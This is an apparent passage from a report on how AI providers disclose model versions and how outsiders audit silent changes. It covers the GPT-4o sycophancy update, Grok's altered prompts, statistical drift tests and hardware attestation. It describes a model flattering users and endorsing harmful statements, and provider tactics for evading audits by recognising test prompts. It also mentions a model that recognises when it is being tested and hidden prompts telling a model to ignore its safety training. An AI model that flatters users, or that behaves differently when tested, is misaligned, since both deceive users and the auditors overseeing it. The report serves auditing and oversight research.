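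*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on 29 questions about their public documents, terms and APIs. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The table shows how many developers met some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 |
| Public changelog or release notes | 8 |
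| Safety results given as numbers | 7 |
| Safety results compared across versions | 6 |
| Documentation offers a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Central list of the snapshots that aliases lead to | 2 |
| Release notes flag changes that affect safety | 2 |
| Safety report names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| Outsiders can verify that the API serves the tested system | 0 |
| Usage policy applies to a particular model version | 0 |

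Developers mostly test their models and publish the results, but they are much worse at stating which version they tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for instance, gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic came closest to reporting evaluations of the exact model it released. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the most a model could do, but those scores don't describe the released product.

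No document can prove what a server is running, so the zero for verification reflects less badly on developers than it seems to. But developers could name the tested snapshot in a safety report in one line, and eight of the nine hadn't done so.

It is harder to identify which model snapshot is running in a chatbot than in an API. None of the seven developers that offer both tells users which snapshot the chatbot uses, and only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.

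Hosting companies add differences of their own. Azure, for example, turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not have. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision saves memory but can change the answers. Replicate identifies each deployment with a hash and keeps old versions available. These examples show that such disclosure is technically possible, but it could still hurt a host's business, especially if the host has to admit that it compresses its models heavily.

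A host may also limit the length of answers or the number of images in a request. *IBIB* (2026), a proposed method for testing business AI systems, includes tasks that can require thirteen images at once or an answer of more than 32,768 tokens. If a host cuts answers off at that length, even a model that could complete the task will fail it, and anyone who sees only the score may blame the model. *IBIB* reports no documented case of this mistake in a published benchmark, but leaderboards don't keep the records that would reveal one.

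Abraham and Bucknall's scores have limits too. One person assigned them, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores measure only what outsiders can see, so a low score isn't evidence of careless or deceptive conduct.

Their judgement that six developers' terms of service restrict independent tests seems harsh, because only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five forbid certain competitive uses, which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover benchmarking. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports cited benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, and researchers regularly publish tests of both companies' models.

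### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Disclosure also depends on what a provider knows about its own change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, this sycophancy included endorsing harmful statements. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI soon withdrew the update and explained what had happened in two posts, on 29 April and 2 May.

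The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. According to OpenAI's 2 May post, *Expanding on sycophancy*, the offline (pre-release) evaluations "generally looked good", even those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and thought the model felt slightly off.

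OpenAI released the update anyway. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, considered this the biggest mistake, because the company trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' impressions. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift during training. The A/B tests were especially weak evidence because a test of whether users like a model also favours flattery, so the update's flattery made it likely to pass.

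In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts, build more guardrails, let more users test models before release and widen its evaluations. It has since developed a way to simulate a model's deployment, which it used to test GPT-5.6 on replayed conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that ordinary evaluations can miss kinds of misbehaviour that a new model introduces, because they rely on handcrafted prompts or on prompts chosen to provoke failures.

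A dated notice of new weights on 25 April would have been useful, even though OpenAI could not have warned users about sycophancy it had not recognised. Users who noticed the flattery could have connected it with the update, and researchers could have marked which of their results came from the older model. Dated notices would also be useful for smaller changes, such as the cut in ChatGPT's thinking time that OpenAI took 25 days to list in 2026.

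### Grok's prompts and images

In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In response, it published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where outsiders could read them and compare versions.

A published prompt is only a copy, so someone with access to the live system can change the prompt there without changing the public file. An employee making an unauthorised change would probably do this. Publication also did not prevent the unauthorised prompt change behind Grok's antisemitic comments two months later. A public file would be a better safeguard if the software that loads the prompt updated the file automatically, because any change would then leave a trace.

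The later case of Grok's sexualised images of minors is harder to reconstruct. The European Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. To assess the case fully, investigators need to know which configuration produced the images, what xAI changed afterwards and whether the change works everywhere people can use Grok. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that uncertainty about versions effectively broke the audit trail.

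If Grok refuses an image request in February, outside researchers can't tell whether xAI retrained the model or put a filter in front of it. The difference matters because a filter in one app gives no protection in another app without it. Researchers also can't rerun the same tests on the December version to measure how much the fix achieved. Regulators may be able to learn more by obtaining xAI's internal records.

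### A model disclosure record

A provider could close many of these gaps by publishing a short record for every configuration it serves and issuing a new one whenever that configuration changes. The table shows what such a record might contain for a fictional chatbot, and which details only an auditor should see.

| Field | Public | Auditors only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weight files; numerical precision | Access to the files, to recompute the hash |
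| System prompt | Hash of the prompt with a secret random number | Full text and the random number |
| Effort and token limits | Default "medium", with its typical reasoning length; answers up to 32,000 tokens | Settings under trial |
| Tools | Web search, version 3; code runner, version 5 | Internal instructions for using them |
| Filters | Version 12; subjects covered | Exact rules, thresholds and error rates |
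| Routing rule | Conversations about self-harm go to model B; users over their limit get model C | Exact triggers and each model's share of traffic |
| Dates and scope | In force from 3 June 2026 for paying users; replaces record 41 | When each group of servers switched |
| Linked evaluations | Results, with the number of the record tested | Test prompts, transcripts and unpublished runs |

The random number in the second row makes it possible to publish a hash without giving away the prompt. If a provider published the hash of the prompt alone, anyone who obtained a leaked copy could confirm that it was genuine, and anyone who knew most of the text could test guesses about the rest. The provider can instead publish

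*c* = *H*(*s* ‖ *p*),

where *H* is the hash function, *p* the prompt and *s* a long random number placed in front of it. Outsiders can't test guesses without *s*. An auditor who later receives *s* and *p* can recompute *c* and confirm that this is the text the provider committed to in June. The provider should keep *s* the same until the prompt changes, since a new random number would make an unchanged prompt look different. Details such as today's date, which change automatically, should stay out of the hashed text for the same reason.

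Auditors need the private column because they can't judge from hashes and version numbers whether a change is dangerous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly commits the companies that sign it to giving independent evaluators adequate information about the model, including the system prompt, relevant training data and past evaluation results, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

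Evaluations of an update should show which answers changed as well as the new overall score. If the old version fails 30 of 1,000 safety prompts and the new one fails 25, the new version looks better, but it may have fixed 20 of the old failures and introduced 15 others. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a release check that looks for such reversals. The check compares both versions on a frozen set of safety prompts, then returns a decision to release the update, block it or escalate it for review. It also produces a short audit card with the paired counts, which would fit in the last row of the record.

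With records like these, researchers who had tested GPT-4o in early April 2025 would have seen a different weights hash on the 25th. Claude Code users would have seen a new prompt hash in April 2026, when Anthropic added a length limit that the changelog didn't mention. The caching bug that discarded Claude's reasoning would not have appeared in the table, because Anthropic didn't know about it. A hash of the harness would have changed on 26 March, when the faulty code went out, but readers would have learned only that the harness had changed.

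### The case against disclosure

Details about safeguards can help the people they are meant to stop. Someone who knows a filter's threshold can rewrite a request until it falls just below it, and someone who knows a weakness in version 11 can look for hosts that haven't moved to version 12. This is a good reason to keep the rules and thresholds private, and sometimes to delay the public notice until every host has updated. It is a weaker reason to hide that a filter exists, because determined attackers can often discover the filter by trial and error, while ordinary users and evaluators may mistake its effects for the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's original plan to silently degrade some of Claude Fable's answers would have made this mistake more likely.

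Trade secrets are a more serious concern for some fields in a disclosure than for others. A competitor learns almost nothing from a hash, but could learn a lot about a company's costs from the share of requests the company sends to a cheaper model. A long system prompt may also contain months of work. Giving such details only to auditors reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because auditors can leak information or later work for a competitor. They would need strict confidentiality rules, which make audits more expensive.

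Developers could also miss important notices if they received too many. In Ristea and Mavroudis's study, OpenAI returned 223 different configuration codes for gpt-4.1 in two months. If every code had come with a notice, developers would have received more than three a day for that model name alone. A provider could avoid this by recording every change in a machine-readable changelog and writing notices only for important ones. Two of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard already offer such a changelog.

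Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a provider log every change to a component such as a prompt, filter or routing policy. The provider would update its documentation when answers to a large set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, and fully re-evaluate the system after a large shift in capabilities or refusals. They expect resistance because these duties raise costs and expose providers to more audits. They also warn that a provider could keep a system's behaviour steady on the chosen prompts while it drifts on others.

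The complete log would still be worth keeping, because providers misjudge their own changes, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update and Anthropic did with its length limit. If either company had logged only the changes it considered important, it might have omitted the one users later needed to find.

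## Detecting changes by testing from outside

Outsiders who can't rely on a provider's notices can look for changes in a system's answers. They can compare today's answers with last month's, or a hosting company's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model. These comparisons work best for detecting large changes that affect every user.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

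The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that people had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. They also tested composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so neither was really checking. Many of the June programs failed only because the model had put formatting marks around the code, and the automated check tried to run those marks as part of the program.

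Chen's group later added composite numbers to the test, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%. The researchers attributed the gap partly to the June version's weaker tendency to reason step by step when asked, which is also a change in behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had presented the two as different versions, so Chen's study did not catch an unannounced change.

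### Comparing two sets of answers

Because answers to one prompt vary by chance, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers. They ask whether both sets could have come from one distribution, meaning the same probability for every possible answer. The test has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia.
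2. The auditor collects ten answers to each prompt from a reference, such as the published weights running on a trusted computer, and ten from the API, with the same settings.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor measures their similarity *k* by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. From these similarities, the auditor estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the two distributions.
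5. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups at random and calculates the distance again, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

The distance in step 4 is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where *y* and *y*′ are two reference answers, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the API, and E stands for the average. In an invented example, two reference answers agree at 30% of positions on average, two API answers at 34%, and a mixed pair at 27%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.54 = 0.10. If the API served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

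The test needs no correct answers or graders, so it works for conversation as well as exam questions. In simulations with known changes to the weights or output, its median power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77%. But commercial APIs usually return text instead of tokens, and differences are harder to detect by comparing characters. When comparing characters, the test always detected Llama 3.1 8B running with 4-bit weights instead of full-precision ones, but it detected 8-bit weights only 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

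The prompts don't have to match the subject of the change if the model was trained further, because training alters weights that the model uses for everything. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on 1,000 programming examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. A new filter that blocks questions about weapons would not change those continuations, so an auditor who cares about refusals has to send requests that might be refused.

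In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of the published weights. Perplexity's differed for all four models, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. (Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.) Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that might affect the answers.

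Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test can't show what a company changed or whether the answers got worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

A trivial difference can also trigger the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, applied the test to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face and detected a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, they detected a difference in 21% of trials.

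### Watching one system over time

For a closed model, the auditor has to compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. If the auditor tests an unchanged system every day with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks is better than even.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor first chooses a behaviour, such as toxicity, and a way to score each answer from 0 to 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth *W* of 1 and bets that the scores of the current system differ from those of the baseline. For each prompt, the baseline gets a score *b* and the current system a score *b*′, and the wealth changes to

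*W* × (1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′)),

where *φ* is a small neural network trained on the scores from earlier prompts. If the two systems behave alike, gains and losses cancel out on average, and no strategy can expect to make money. If they differ, the network learns how, and the wealth tends to grow.

The auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches 20 times the starting stake. In a fair game, the chance of reaching that threshold is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop once the wealth reaches the threshold, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. If the wealth grew by 1% per prompt, for example, the test would end after about 300 prompts.

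Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models and on versions of them whose safety training they had removed in stages. With 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Auditors can also set a tolerance, which divides each gain by a number slightly above one, so that the test flags only larger differences. This suits a regulator who would accept small changes in a certified model. The method measures behaviour people care about, but only one behaviour at a time, and the auditor needs access to the old version or a saved set of its answers.

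Log-probability tracking is much more sensitive than testing for a particular behaviour, but it does not show whether any particular behaviour has changed. Some APIs return each token with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these values. The values vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The researchers therefore average them over several requests in each of two periods and use the shuffling procedure to judge whether the averages differ.

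In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

Chauvin's group checked 189 endpoints at ten companies hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No company confirmed any of them. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

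None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change large enough to count. One of them, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, returned 129 different configuration codes in the 2026 fingerprint study. The two studies cover different periods, and Chauvin's group counted only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual variation. Still, this makes it more plausible that many of OpenAI's codes reflect changes with little effect on the answers.

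The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned. It also observes only the first token, so it can miss a change that affects only later ones, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. It could miss a cut in reasoning effort for the same reason. Providers can also block such checks unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

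### When only part of the traffic changes

A provider may send only some requests to a different model. If 10% of requests go to that model, the average answer shifts a tenth as far as it would if all of them did, and detecting the smaller shift takes about a hundred times as many samples.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proposes IRIS, a method that looks for single answers the genuine model would rarely give. The tester prompts the model for short random strings, such as 16 binary digits. Language models are poor at producing random strings, and each departs from randomness in its own way. A classifier trained on strings from the genuine model and from possible substitutes scores each answer, and a string that looks untypical enough of the genuine model counts as a "tell".

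Let *ε* be the share of altered traffic and *q* the chance that an answer from the altered version is a tell. Each query then has at least a chance *εq* of revealing the change, so the chance that *m* queries all miss it is at most (1 − *εq*)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−*εqm*). Setting this equal to *δ*, the acceptable risk of missing the change, gives

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*).

Zhang and colleagues measured *q* at 0.42 for a small Qwen3 model with 4-bit weights in place of 16-bit ones. If 10% of the traffic goes to the 4-bit version and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the auditor needs *m* = 3.0 / (0.1 × 0.42), or about 72 queries. If the share is 1%, the auditor needs ten times as many.

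The formula limits only the risk of missing a change. The genuine model also produces occasional tells. If it does so on 5% of queries, 72 queries will include at least one tell about 97% of the time, so a single tell would not prove that the model had changed. If one tell is enough to raise an alarm, keeping the risk of a false alarm to 5% requires the genuine model's rate to be below about 1 in 1,440. Confirming a rate that low takes some 4,300 genuine answers without a tell. The auditor can instead count the tells and test whether there are more than the genuine model would be expected to produce. With a genuine rate of 5% and the other numbers unchanged, this takes roughly 500 queries.

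On commercial models, IRIS also detects substitution less reliably when it affects less of the traffic. Zhang's group mixed real answers from 17 models to imitate a dishonest intermediary and sent 80 queries per audit. Among the 80% of model pairs that were different enough to tell apart, IRIS detected the substitution in 85% of trials when it affected 30% of the traffic, and in 30% of trials when it affected 10%. The false alarm rate averaged 1.7%.

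The researchers made those substitutions themselves. As evidence that substitutions also happen in practice, they cite another group's survey of unofficial resellers, in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A reseller substituting one model for another is a different case from OpenAI or Anthropic adjusting their own products.

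### Detecting lower reasoning effort

Zhang and colleagues exclude changes in reasoning effort from what IRIS is meant to detect. They are concerned with companies that profit from swapping models, and argue that a customer who pays per token can see a cut in reasoning on the bill. But a subscriber on a flat monthly fee has no such bill, and lower effort saves the provider money.

The effort setting did affect the random strings that models produced. When asked for random digits, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b began 41% of its answers with 274 at minimal effort and 8% at another effort setting. In audits of 80 queries, IRIS flagged a change between minimal and high effort in 61% of trials, compared with 78% for a switch to a different model. Such a result could show that a provider had changed something, but not that users were getting worse work.

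To find out about the work, an auditor has to compare success on tasks, and small losses take a great many runs to detect. Suppose that the success rate falls from 80% to 77%. This is roughly the drop that Anthropic eventually traced to Claude Code's length limit, if its "3%" meant percentage points. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of independent runs needed for each version is

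*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Each run either succeeds or fails, and the middle term measures how much those results vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many runs. At a dollar a run, comparing the two versions would cost almost $6,000.

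Pairing, which means giving both versions the same tasks, lowers this number because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise and only the tasks on which the results differ matter. Suppose that on 6% of all tasks the old version succeeds and the new one fails, and on another 3% the reverse happens. The net loss is still three points, but about 780 tasks are enough to detect it. Pairing reduces the number of tasks by less when a model's result on the same task often varies by chance. It also requires the auditor to have saved the old result for each task, not just the overall score.

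Token counts can reveal a change in the amount of reasoning much sooner. Many APIs report how many tokens a model used, including those in reasoning that the user never sees. If the standard deviation of the count across runs is about equal to its mean, an auditor can detect a 30% cut with about 175 runs per version, or fewer if the runs are paired by task. The count works well as a warning, but it doesn't show whether the cut did any harm.

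Chatbots often don't show token counts, but an auditor can estimate the number of hidden tokens from the wait before the first visible word and the speed at which the answer then appears. A wait of 60 seconds followed by text at 50 tokens per second suggests about 3,000 hidden tokens. The estimate is rough because the wait also includes time in a queue and some products release text at an artificial pace. Timing a second model from the same provider at the same moments helps rule out a change in server load.

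### Changes that outside tests miss

Even a test designed to be hard to detect can miss a common cost-saving measure. Zhu and colleagues send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once and to a trusted local copy of the model 100 times. They score every answer by how its tokens rank in the local copy's list of likely tokens. If the API runs the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of local answers, so about a tenth of its answers should land in each tenth of the ranking. If they cluster at one end, the API is running something different from the local copy.

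Averaged over every possible share of altered traffic, this rank-based uniformity test detected hidden system prompts urging a model to ignore its safety training in 86% to 90% of trials. The average was 39% to 64% for 4-bit versions. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, and the two rival tests were also unreliable. A change that 100 ordinary prompts can't reveal probably matters little in ordinary use, but it could still affect rare answers to dangerous requests, which ordinary prompts seldom include.

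A provider that wants to avoid detection has more options. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several:

- Compressing the model. Classifiers trained to tell 8-bit versions from the originals by their text were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
- Mixing models. With 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Model Equality Testing lost almost all its power once the 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers.
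- Changing what the model believes about itself. A system prompt that tells another company's model that it is Llama often defeats an auditor who simply asks which model is answering.
- Recognising the test. A provider can keep a list of known benchmark questions, send those to the genuine model and send everything else to a cheaper one.
- Withholding information. Several large providers removed or restricted a feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the full probabilities behind each token. In March 2025, Anthropic's API returned no log probabilities at all.

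Cai's group presents these as things a dishonest provider could do, and did not catch a company doing them. But some of the probes would be easy to recognise, because hardly any real customer sends the letter "x" every hour or asks for 16 random bits. When Zhang and colleagues reworded their requests to be less conspicuous, a simple classifier still recognised three of the four new versions. Hiding the bits inside a made-up device log line got past a filter that looked for bare strings of digits, but the researchers still consider it an open problem to test a provider that understands what the probe is for.

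When a provider shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, testers lose the most direct evidence of a change in effort. If they could read the full reasoning, they could count its steps and see whether the model still checked its work. Instead, they have to rely on the provider's token count, which they can't verify. The dispute over Laurenzo's figures for Claude Code arose partly because her saved files no longer contained the reasoning.

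Most of these methods also need a trusted reference. For an open model, an auditor can download the weights, but Cai and colleagues found that the distance between two copies of one model can be large even with a reputable host, because hosts use different software. IRIS told apart 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same open model. For a closed model, the reference is a set of earlier answers, which only show how the API behaved when someone collected them. If evaluators tested the system in March and monitoring started in May, the monitoring can't show whether the system changed in April. Evaluators could close this gap by saving a few thousand answers, with token counts and log probabilities where available, on the days of the evaluation.

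Cai's group concludes that text alone can't give strong assurance against a determined provider. The group suggests hardware-based proof of which model ran, but this requires the provider's cooperation.

### Volkswagen and unannounced tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a documented case of a product that detected when it was being tested. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car on rollers followed a fixed routine. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

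Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference without seeing the code. In a 2014 study for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, they drove three diesel cars carrying portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that the equipment and routes hadn't caused the high readings.

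The road figures were so informative because the researchers could compare them with laboratory results for the same cars. AI evaluators can make a similar comparison by running the same prompts twice, once through access the provider arranged for the evaluation and once through ordinary accounts. If the system gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts through the arranged access and 7% through ordinary accounts, running about 270 prompts through each gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

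Testers using an ordinary account should look like ordinary customers in every way the provider could notice. They pay the normal price, use the same app or coding tool as customers and keep the default settings. They write new prompts in the style of real users, because a provider can recognise published ones, and spread them over several days, places and accounts. Testing the product itself also matters when the provider isn't trying to deceive testers. For example, in the spring of 2026, tests through Anthropic's API would have missed everything that had gone wrong in Claude Code.

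A gap between the two routes doesn't prove deception, because the ordinary account may have been part of an A/B test or its requests may have gone to other servers. Testers can check for some of these causes by repeating the comparison with new accounts. They can't do much about a model that recognises a test from the prompts, whichever account sends them. Sending many harmful requests may also lead the provider to suspend the account or apply stricter filters than most customers get.

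Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit. The regulators made clear they would not approve the company's diesel models for the next year without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The university researchers had shown that the cars behaved differently on the road, but they had no power to make the company explain why.

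## Proving which configuration ran

A cooperative provider can offer much better evidence than outside tests can. It can run the model on hardware that produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software and data the machine loaded. Anyone who kept the statement from the day of the evaluation can compare it with a current one. The comparison covers only the parts of the configuration that the provider includes in the statement.

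### How attestation works

Some processors can set aside part of a computer as an enclave. They encrypt its memory and keep out all other software, including the operator's own. For a hosted model, attestation then takes five steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the firmware and the software it is about to run, and stores the hashes where that software cannot rewrite them.
2. The software receives the model's weights and hashes them too. The weights usually arrive after startup because the files are so large. A dishonest program could report any hash it liked for them, so this second hash is only as good as the software that the chip measured in the first step.
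3. The verifier sends a random number, which stops the operator from answering with an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that the operator cannot extract from it.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, then compares the hashes with those recorded at the evaluation.

The signed statement also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created. Users encrypt their requests with this key, so only the attested program can read them. Without the key, an operator could show the statement from one machine and answer requests from another.

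Ristea and Mavroudis compare such a statement to the hash of a file. If the operator changes anything the statement covers, the statement changes too, so a safety claim tied to it stays bound to the system as long as the system still produces the same statement.

### Hashing the whole configuration

Suppose that a provider wants one hash to cover a chatbot's weights, system prompt, effort limit and filter version. Nobody can work out a real hash such as SHA-256 by hand in reasonable time, so this example uses a toy version with invented numbers. The weights and the prompt already have short hashes of their own, 4,821 and 1,377. The effort limit is 32,000 reasoning tokens, and the filter is version 12. Starting with the first number, multiply by 31, add the next number and keep the remainder after dividing by 9,973. Then repeat:

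4,821 × 31 + 1,377 = 150,828, remainder 1,233

1,233 × 31 + 32,000 = 70,223, remainder 412

412 × 31 + 12 = 12,784, remainder 2,811

Evaluators record 2,811 in March. In May the provider halves the effort limit and changes nothing else. The first line stays the same, but the second now gives 4,358 and the third gives 5,461.

| Part | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,821 | 4,821 |
| System prompt | 1,377 | 1,377 |
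| Effort limit | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Filter version | 12 | 12 |
| Hash of all four | 2,811 | 5,461 |

In the toy version, it is easy to find two configurations with the same hash. Raising the original effort limit by 9,973, to 41,973, gives 2,811 again. Nobody knows a practical way to find two configurations with the same SHA-256 hash.

The combined hash doesn't show how much the system changed. Lowering the token limit by one would change the hash as completely as replacing the model would. A verifier who also has the four separate values can at least see which part changed.

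A provider could replace a filter and forget to change its version number, so hashing the filter's files is safer than hashing the version number. If the effort setting is the word "medium" and the serving software converts that word into a number of tokens, the hash also has to cover that software.

A verifier who had only the hash of the weights would have seen 4,821 both times. The hash also wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's server bugs of 2025 or the altered prompt behind Grok's antisemitic comments. Some serving software can even compress the weights while loading them, so the model may run on weights that differ from the hashed files.

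### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect a benchmark result with the model that later answers users. The design is for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider can't prepare the model for them.

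The auditor and the model provider both check the enclave's attestation and send it their encrypted files. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model and releases one overall result. It also signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to that result, and publishes it in a public log.

A second enclave serves the users. It downloads the statement from the log, hashes the model the provider loads, and stops if the hashes don't match. With each answer, the user receives a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer from an audited model could give this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

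The group, from the University of Cambridge, built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had to run with its weights compressed to 4 bits and on ordinary processors instead of the GPUs normally used for language models. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic requests.

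| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Knowledge questions correct | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same processor cores without one, mainly because the enclave required a larger machine. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more. By the prices in the table, the test cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. The paper gives an overhead of 21.7 times over GPU inference, but that figure fits the setup without an enclave.

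Most of this is a limitation of the prototype. Newer GPUs can work inside an enclave, and Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a similar Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at a time, as on a busy service, the secure mode reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, about 3%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15%. Neither group tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones, which have to be spread over many GPUs. Schnabl's group wrote in 2025 that the secure mode did not yet work across several GPUs.

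Because of memory limits, the group added a step in which a provider can have an enclave compress a large model and sign a statement that the small version came from it. The auditor tests the small version, and the provider deploys the large one and presents the audit as a valid approximation. This needs some caution, because the statement proves only where the small version came from. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the uncompressed one on the knowledge questions, though a difference in context size may account for part of the gap, so a safety result could differ as well.

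The design also requires everyone to trust the maker of the secure hardware. In the prototype, Amazon made that hardware and also owned the computers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the test questions.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

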